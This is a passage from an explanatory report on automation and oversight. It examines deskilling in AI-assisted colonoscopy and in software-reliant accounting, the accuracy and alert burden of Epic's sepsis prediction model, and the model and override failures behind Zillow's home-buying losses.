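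Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) published an objection from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, that this increase in workload might have caused the fall in detection. The objection is reasonable, but many of the extra examinations presumably replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

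The patients from the waiting lists may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often male, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients. They also did not know how long the endoscopists had spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether the endoscopists were rushing.

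The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain the overall fall only if results in the first period had been unusually good overall.

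Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still performed nearly half of their examinations without it, and people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the endoscopists' skills would not change much in so short a time. They use this argument to rule out an ordinary decline unrelated to AI, but it also counts against forgetting as the explanation.

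A lapse of attention is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. If this happened in Poland, the doctors might recover quickly once they noticed the problem, whereas lost knowledge takes longer to rebuild.

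Later evidence has not settled the matter. In a prospective study of AI in colonoscopy, another group of researchers reported that detection had not declined and found no evidence of deskilling. They cautioned that only large, long-term studies could show whether AI-supported colonoscopy changes patients' outcomes. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work periods with and without AI in random order. Researchers could then separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, such as the suspension of screening.

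### The accountants who forgot how to depreciate

Loss of knowledge is easier to see in a seven-year case. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. One of its units kept other companies' accounts, including records of fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars.

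Depreciation spreads the cost of such an asset over the years a company uses it. In AccComp's country, the rules for company accounts and for tax often give different amounts for the same asset. Accountants have to track these differences each year, because an error that builds up over several years is hard to trace. There was little official guidance, and people learned the work mainly by doing it.

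In 2008 AccComp bought software to do most of this work. The accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The software calculated the amounts, filled in a report that looked like the official tax form and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. It rarely made mistakes, and its supplier updated it whenever the law changed.

The accountants stopped thinking about how the software reached its figures. They submitted its reports unchecked, although they were legally responsible for them, and one accountant recalled pasting its suggested answers into her replies to the tax office. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because staff knew they could look something up if they needed to.

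AccComp's managers had foreseen some of this risk. They made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. But they only encouraged the others to attend courses and never assessed their knowledge, and one accountant admitted to not paying attention during the internal sessions. Reports went out on time and the tax office had fewer questions than before, so neither staff nor managers saw a reason to worry. The team leader later said nobody had recognised the possibility of skill loss while the software was in use.

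In 2015 senior managers decided to move the company onto a single accounting system and withdrew the old software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The colleague responsible for keeping up the team's knowledge disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not add up. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the old software had always done so and the accountants had not known it needed doing.

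AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the errors and produced correct tax reports. The accountants asked for automation in the new system, but managers replied that the accountants should have the knowledge themselves. The head of the unit was surprised by how little of that knowledge remained. When she asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

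Gaube and colleagues treat handover, a person taking over when a system fails or reaches its limits, as the least demanding form of effective oversight. AccComp could not manage even this, although the software had not failed and the managers had chosen the date.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two vicious circles. In the first, an accountant who relies on the software stops paying attention and forgets how to do the task, which makes the task harder and the software more necessary. In the second, managers see the savings, conclude that nothing is wrong, and do not enforce training, so the accountants' skills decline further.

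The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. They were recalling events from years earlier, and nobody had measured their skills before or after. Two of the accountants had joined around the time the software arrived and had never learned the task in detail, much like Bainbridge's second generation of operators. Poor planning was also to blame, since the managers withdrew the software without finding out everything it did. Still, accountants who knew the task would probably have noticed that a step was missing.

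### Practice, drills and rotation

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. The Polish study comes closest to testing this idea, and the result is discouraging, because detection fell even though doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI. But the study had no comparison group that always used AI, and detection might have fallen further there. Unaided work may also do more to preserve knowledge than to keep people attentive.

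Doctors who practise without the AI can harm patients by missing something it would have caught. The lender's officers would get practice without this risk from the random sample of files they decide before seeing the model's advice, because they can still change their decisions once they see it.

Where unaided work is impractical, Bainbridge recommended simulators. A simple one is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she advised teaching general ways of solving problems. She saw an irony in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to provide intelligence. She also warned against making a system fail more often to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. Planting errors in loan files carries the same risk, although the lender could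 reduce it by telling officers afterwards which errors were planted.

In an office, a drill could simply mean preparing one client's report by hand each year and comparing it with the software's version. At AccComp this would probably have exposed the problem long before 2015. After the problem came to light, the firm made training compulsory, held workshops on example cases and had the accountants write their own manuals. The accountants also studied tax law and worked backwards from old reports to see how the software had calculated its figures. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, according to the researchers. The recovery shows that people can relearn such a task, but not which measure helped most, because AccComp introduced them all at once and had no comparison group.

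Rotation addresses a different weakness. AccComp had relied on one person to maintain everyone's knowledge. If the accountants had taken turns in that role, they would all have had to learn the rules well enough to teach them, and one resignation would have harmed the firm less. After the crisis, managers wanted the expertise to come from the whole team. But AccComp did not test rotation, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave tests of ways to prevent skill loss to future research.

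Budzyń and colleagues propose studying explanations and cognitive forcing as ways to prevent skill loss. AccComp's accountants had explanations but seldom read them. Cognitive forcing at least makes people do the task before they see the system's answer. However, the experiments described earlier measured whether it improved immediate decisions, not whether participants could still do the task months later.

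Managers can look for warning signs without a formal test. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest asking whether staff know what the system is doing, check its output and keep up with changes in their field. The unit head's question about where a figure came from would have been worth asking every few months.

No organisation can preserve every skill, and practice takes time that automation was supposed to save. In an article on the AccComp case, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks that complacency caught his team off guard. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see no harm in losing a skill that is truly obsolete. Losing a skill becomes dangerous when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, which could also happen to radiologists who rely on AI in screening or programmers who review AI-written code. An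 organisation that decides not to maintain a skill should arrange in advance for someone else to do the work when the system is unavailable. AccComp found its consultants only after the errors had reached its clients and the tax agency.

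## A sepsis alarm in American hospitals, from 2018 to 2026

Many American hospitals used a sepsis alarm that was wrong far more often than it was right. AccComp's software, by contrast, was nearly always right, and the trouble began when managers withdrew it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, are also common in patients with other illnesses.

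### How a score becomes an alert

Many hospitals keep their patient records in software sold by Epic Systems. In 2018 the company added the Epic Sepsis Model to that software. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that by 2021 the model was in use by 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals.

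The first version was a logistic regression. It multiplied each fact in a patient's record by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. One of the facts was whether the patient had received antibiotics. The software recalculated the score every few minutes throughout the stay and, when the score reached a threshold, alerted staff, who were supposed to check the patient for sepsis.

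Each hospital sets its own threshold. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but interrupts staff more often about patients who do not have it.

### One right alert in eight

In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which they described as the first independent test of the model. External validation means testing a model on people, places or periods not used to build it. The researchers tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%.

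The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This measure, which Agarwal and colleagues also used for radiologists, is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis patients the alarm would catch against the share of other patients it would wrongly flag, at every possible threshold. The area combines all the thresholds into one number, which is useful for comparing models, but a hospital ward has to use a single threshold.

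At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33%. It also flagged 17% of the hospitalisations without sepsis.

For a ward, the useful figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Of 1,000 patients, 70 have sepsis, and the alarm catches 33% of them, or 23. It also flags 17% of the other 930, or 158. Staff therefore receive 181 alerts, of which 23 are right, roughly one in eight. In general,

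positive predictive value = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the share of patients without sepsis whom the alarm flags, and *p* the share of all patients who have sepsis.

Positive predictive value falls as a condition becomes rarer, even if the model stays the same. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, this alarm would catch 7 of them and wrongly flag 167 others, so only about one alert in 25 would be right. The area under the curve would still be 0.63, so a hospital that knows only that number cannot tell how many false alarms its nurses will face.

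A check takes minutes and a missed case of sepsis can be fatal, so seven unnecessary checks for each case might be justified. But doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged. Only 183 had not received them promptly, so by that measure about one alert in 38 could have given staff information they needed. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Medical students in the prescribing experiment overlooked more harmful drugs when the system failed to flag them, and a nurse might likewise be reassured by the absence of an alert.

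Part of the dispute with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis begins. Billing codes can also change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites research showing that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight when the US government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. The reported death rate among these patients fell, presumably because hospitals had begun to record milder cases.

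### More alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by counting the alerts that a threshold of 6 would generate in 24 hospitals in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day.

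| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

The nurses' complaints coincided with a rise in alerts at Michigan, but the rise does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations. COVID-19 may have changed the mix of patients in a way that made the model's predictions worse, which they call dataset shift. Or the patients may really have been sicker. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone, and more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

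The table shows that the cancelled operations could explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen from 9% to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or whose data resembled those of patients with sepsis.

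Both explanations count as dataset shift in the wider sense used for the lender. If patients were sicker, the inputs shifted, and the extra alerts may be correct. If fever and fast breathing now often mean COVID-19 rather than the bacterial infections the model was built on, that is concept drift, and many of the extra alerts will be wrong. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, so its results cannot distinguish between the two. Kamran and colleagues cite other research in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly. This is evidence against a collapse in accuracy, but it does not show that the old threshold was still suitable.

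Nurses had to respond to the extra alerts, whatever caused them. Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have led to unsuitable care for a COVID-19 patient. The hospital could therefore reasonably pause the alerts before anyone knew the cause.

### Accuracy before treatment begins

Doctors often begin treating sepsis before the patient meets its formal definition. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at ten o'clock, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. At half past ten the model's score rises above 6, partly because the record now shows antibiotics. At eleven the patient's test results meet the definition of sepsis. A standard validation would count this as a warning half an hour in advance, even though the doctor already suspected an infection and had started treatment.

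Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. To measure its effect, they examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test of lactate (which builds up in the blood during severe illness) as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. They then scored the model three times, each time using fewer of its predictions.

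| Predictions included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss on the strictest test. About 5% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so staff would have found as many cases by checking the same number of patients at random. Some hospitals had counted predictions from the entire stay, as in the first row, which may explain why they had reported good results.

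Doctors' decisions may not explain all of the model's earlier accuracy. Predictions made before treatment are also made earlier, when less data is available. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when staff first suspected sepsis and 79 by the time the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but none of the doctors' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The fall for Epic's model was larger, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that its accuracy depended on doctors' decisions as well as on the amount of data available.

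Finlayson and colleagues cite a related finding that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result. A test ordered at three in the morning usually means someone is worried. This information can make a model accurate on past records, but it adds little for the person who ordered the test and could even mislead them. If a doctor's own antibiotic order raises the score, and the doctor takes the alert as independent confirmation, they make the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one shadow twice.

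The study covered one medical centre and cannot show which patients doctors would have overlooked without the alarm. However, its result is consistent with another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

### How a useful alert spoils the record

The first version's main fault was that it gave doctors too little information. An alarm that does help them creates a different problem, because it changes the records analysts use to evaluate and retrain it.

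As an invented example, suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of vital signs will go into septic shock without early treatment, and that early treatment prevents three-quarters of these cases.

| | Patients with an alert | Cases of shock | Risk according to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0 | 40 | 40% |
| With the alarm | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| After retraining on the new record | 0 | 40 | 40% |

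At first the model correctly learns from old records that these patients have a 40% risk of shock. It flags all 100, staff treat them early, and only 10 go into shock. An analyst who compares alerts with outcomes counts 90 false alarms, though 30 of those patients avoided shock because of the alert. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will learn a risk of only 10% for this pattern, which may be too low to trigger an alert. If so, staff get no warning, and 40 of the next 100 patients go into shock.

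The second row looks just like concept drift to the analyst, because patients with the same vital signs now have a different outcome. Refitting the model to recent outcomes was right for the lender, but here it would damage a working model.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated how large such effects could be. They used the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to calculate what would have happened if doctors had acted on a model's predictions. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. In each case they set the model to identify 90% of the patients at risk and measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly classified as not at risk.

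After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of specificity. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of specificity if the hospital had already been using one for kidney injury, because its training records included patients whom the older model had helped. When a hospital used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide because the losses depend heavily on doctors' behaviour and the strength of the treatment, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating that worked in every situation.

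The simulation shows that retraining can do harm, but it doesn't measure how often this has happened in practice. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may appear to be the least accurate. A hospital could therefore abandon a model for seeming inaccurate when its predictions had helped clinicians treat patients successfully.

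Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that makes a model look better than it is. In their hypothetical example, doctors reserve a machine that oxygenates the blood for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get the machine and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient. If the machine has since improved enough to save these patients, nobody will find out, because none of them are put on it.

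Sepsis alarms can inflate their own accuracy in another way. Many studies count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics and the patient shows signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a doubtful case, the patient may meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct. An alarm can therefore prevent some of the cases it predicts and cause other patients to be counted as having sepsis, and readers cannot tell from the accuracy figures alone which effect is larger.

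For this reason Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. A log of which patients had alerts and what treatment followed would let analysts separate patients whom the model affected from those it did not. This only partly solves the problem, because the patients without alerts were healthier to begin with. Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials in which randomly chosen wards or hospitals use the model and others do not, so that researchers can compare patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive and may take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend building models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, but this requires either trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

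### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. For a fair comparison, they found the score at which each health system would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

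| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Other patients flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, version 2's area under the curve was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign.

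Most of its alerts were still false. At Michigan, about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, the same proportion as in 2021, although the model now caught 60% of cases, up from 33% for the old one. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

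The table also leaves out some sepsis cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all cases. The alarm caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. Some of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alarm, but a hospital that expects the software to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would find that it catches fewer.

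The sites with the most complex patients had the weakest results. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes a similar finding from a study of version 1 at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, so an alarm may be least accurate in the hospitals that most need one. The reason may be that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

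Part of the variation may come from whom the researchers count. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. The area under the curve was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure includes many people who went home the same day, whom the model could easily rank as low-risk. That figure also varied from 0.85 under one widely used definition of sepsis to 0.94 under another.

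*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports an even larger gap at three hospitals near Boston, using a version of the model without local tuning. Most studies judge the model by each patient's highest score, which here gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But nurses see alerts as they arrive, without knowing which score will be the patient's highest. When the researchers judged the predictions hour by hour, the area under the curve fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. These results come from one health system, and the hourly figures depend on choices such as how far ahead the model must predict. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a different method, and got 0.75 to 0.86 over the next four hours.

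### Local tests, alert budgets and an off switch

Borrowing another hospital's threshold could be a serious mistake. If Michigan had used Emory's score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and possibly far fewer. If MetroHealth had used Michigan's score of 14, it would have caught more cases but had many more false alarms. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. Hospitals often adopt such tools without first doing this.

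Mass General Brigham shows how to do this safely. It trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently for more than five months in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to staff. The alerts could therefore neither prevent sepsis nor prompt the orders that define it. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy during this period. However, five months is short, and a silent test cannot show what happens once doctors start responding. A hospital should repeat the test after the alarm goes live and separately count the alerts that arrived before anyone suspected sepsis.

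Silent testing also gives the hospital the figures for an alert budget, a limit on how many alerts a ward can handle properly. Suppose a hospital has 47 alerts a day and a nurse needs ten minutes to check each patient. The checks take nearly eight hours. A rise of 43%, as in spring 2020, would bring this to 67 alerts and more than eleven hours. With a budget of 55 alerts a day, the hospital would have noticed the problem from its own counts, perhaps before the nurses complained. Counting alerts requires no diagnoses, so the warning comes at once. But the count shows only that something has changed, and someone still has to find out whether the patients are sicker or the model is wrong.

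The easiest way to stay within an alert budget is to silence the alarm for several hours after each alert. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of those that remained were still false. More seriously, when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the area under the hourly curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that seems false, and the silence then hides the later one that matters. Raising the threshold also misses some cases, but the hospital can calculate how many. Another option is to have a nurse do a quick bedside check before anyone calls a doctor, so that each false alert takes less staff time.

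Someone must also have the authority to act on these figures. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee of people who understand both the software and its use on the wards, with a simple way for frontline staff to report that something looks wrong. The committee should be told in advance about new equipment, software and coding rules. In one case they cite, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly deteriorated because the hospital had changed its data software, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Depending on the cause of a problem, the committee might retrain the model or turn it off for a time. In their study of the 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues say that any health system using AI in patient care has a responsibility to be able to assess and disable alerts quickly.

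Turning off an alarm is harder once staff rely on it. In the 2026 study, researchers wanted to run both versions silently side by side but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Neither that study nor the one at Mass General Brigham measured whether version 2 reduces deaths, so a committee cannot say how many lives a pause would put at risk. The committee can prepare for a pause by having staff keep practising with the simple checklists of vital signs that hospitals used before these models, and by deciding in advance who will use them while the alarm is off.

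## Zillow's home buying, and a retailer that tested its managers' overrides

From 2018 to 2021 Zillow, an American property website, used predictive models to buy homes for resale. It closed the business after losing hundreds of millions of dollars. A wrong price forecast was harder to undo than a false sepsis alert, which a nurse can dismiss in a few minutes, because Zillow already owned the house by the time it discovered the error. Investors later claimed that managers had raised the models' offers to buy more homes. A car-parts retailer had recently tested whether such overrides help.

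### How Zillow priced a home

*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in the investors' lawsuit, describes how the service, Zillow Offers, worked. Zillow's website already displayed a "Zestimate", a model's estimate of current value, for more than 100 million American homes. An owner who liked the figure could ask for an offer. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the home, repaired it and put it on the market. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some areas, with no pricing expert involved.

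Even a perfect Zestimate would not have been enough, because Zillow also had to predict what the home would sell for later. CNN Business' *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* quotes a Zillow spokesman who called the Zestimate a starting point and said the difficulty was forecasting prices three to six months ahead.

On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said it had wanted to be a market maker, a dealer that earns a small margin on many trades without betting on prices. It aimed to keep its average profit or loss per home within 2% of break-even, before interest.

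This left little room for error. Suppose Zillow expects to resell a home for $400,000 and to spend $28,000 on repairs, upkeep and selling costs. It offers $364,000, which leaves a profit of $8,000, or 2%. (The costs are realistic. According to figures that Zillow (2021) gave on its August earnings call, they came to about 7% of the resale price.)

| Resale price compared with the forecast | Resale price | Profit or loss |
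|---|---|---|
| 4% higher | $416,000 | +$24,000 |
| As forecast | $400,000 | +$8,000 |
| 2% lower | $392,000 | $0 |
| 5% lower | $380,000 | −$12,000 |
| 8% lower | $368,000 | −$24,000 |

A company that buys thousands of homes may still make its margin if its model values one home 5% too high and another 5% too low, because mistakes about individual homes can cancel out. But a mistake about the whole market affects every home the company owns.

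### From 808 purchases a quarter to 9,680

Zillow stopped buying homes early in the pandemic and restarted slowly, buying 808 in the third quarter of 2020. House prices then rose faster than its models had predicted, and in the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.8% per home before interest, almost three times the top of its target range. Underestimating the rise also made its offers less attractive to sellers, and according to the lawsuit it was missing its purchase targets.

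In August 2021, Zillow's executives told investors that better models and stronger offers had persuaded more owners to sell. The company had bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter, more than twice as many as in the first. Chief executive Rich Barton said it was back on track to reach its goal of buying 5,000 homes a month, and he expected profits per home to return to the target range.

House prices rose more slowly in the second half of the year. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The value of its inventory rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021 (Zillow, *Reported Consolidated Results*).

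Forecasters disagreed about where home prices were heading. In September, Zillow publicly forecast that American home prices would rise by 11.7% over twelve months, according to *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook* (Lambert, 2021). Fortune (2021) called Zillow's outlook an outlier and noted that CoreLogic, another property data company, expected a rise of only 2.2%. Zillow used a different model to price its offers, but the gap between the two forecasts suggests how uncertain prices were for a business with a 2% margin.

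On 18 October, Zillow paused new purchases and blamed a backlog of repairs. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Barton said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

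The company expected to write down another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter. Zillow (2022) told shareholders in February that it had written down $93 million, because homes had sold for more than it expected. Its forecast for the last two months of the year had also been badly wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. The homes it sold that quarter still lost an average of $24,738 each before interest, or 6.2% of the resale price. Over the whole year, the segment that included home buying lost $881 million before tax.

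Barton told analysts that Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. He worried more about size, because he thought the business needed to be ten or twenty times larger to offer fair prices and make a steady profit. At 5,000 homes a month and $400,000 a home, a 5% error that lasted six months would cost $600 million, more than the $545 million Zillow's internet business earned before tax in 2021.

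### What managers did to the offers

The most detailed account of human overrides comes from the investors' complaint, which relies partly on former employees. According to the complaint, managers concluded in spring 2021 that the models were underestimating price growth. They launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up with competitors, and from about June to August they added "overlays" that raised offers above the level the algorithm and the pricing analysts had chosen. The 2022 order gives the average increase as 4–8% across all markets. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a later order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, puts it at up to 7%.

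According to the complaint, Zillow also tried to recover some of the extra money it was paying for homes by asking contractors to do less work on each home for lower pay. Many contractors allegedly took fewer jobs or refused them altogether, so a backlog of unrepaired homes built up. This raised Zillow's costs and left it exposed to changes in house prices for longer.

No court has established that any of this happened. The judge had to assume the allegations were true when he decided in 2022 to let most of the case proceed. In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million to settle (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial to test the claims.

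If the overlays were real, they were about the right size for a market that kept rising as fast as before. Paying 4–8% more for each home would have reduced profit by about 3.5 to 7 percentage points of the resale price. Second-quarter profit was 5.8%, so the result would have been between a 2.3% profit and a 1.2% loss, close to Zillow's target.

But Zillow also upgraded the Zestimate in June so it would respond faster to market trends. If the new version already captured the rise in prices, an overlay would have counted the same rise twice. The radiologists who treated the AI's view of an X-ray as independent of their own made a similar mistake.

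### Concept drift, adverse selection or a decision to buy more

Zillow's executives mainly blamed the market. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said the company's forecasting had failed to keep up when price growth accelerated, and that growth then slowed sharply. This would be concept drift, since a home with the same features and the same recent price history would have a different resale value a few months later. The forecasts erred in both directions, which supports this explanation, but executives had a reason to prefer it to one that blamed their own decisions.

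Sellers' choices could have caused losses even in a stable market, through what economists call adverse selection. Owners know things about their homes that are not in a model's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour, and they can ask an estate agent for a second opinion. They are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the buyer ends up with the homes it has overvalued.

In this invented example, the model's offers are correct on average:

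| Offer | Owners who receive it | Owners who accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 100 | 2 |
| Correct | 100 | 8 |
| 5% too high | 100 | 20 |

Of the 300 owners, 30 accept, and the company overpays for their homes by an average of 3%, which turns a planned 2% profit into a loss. A test on all 300 homes would show no bias in the model, so the company has to check the model's accuracy separately on the homes it buys.

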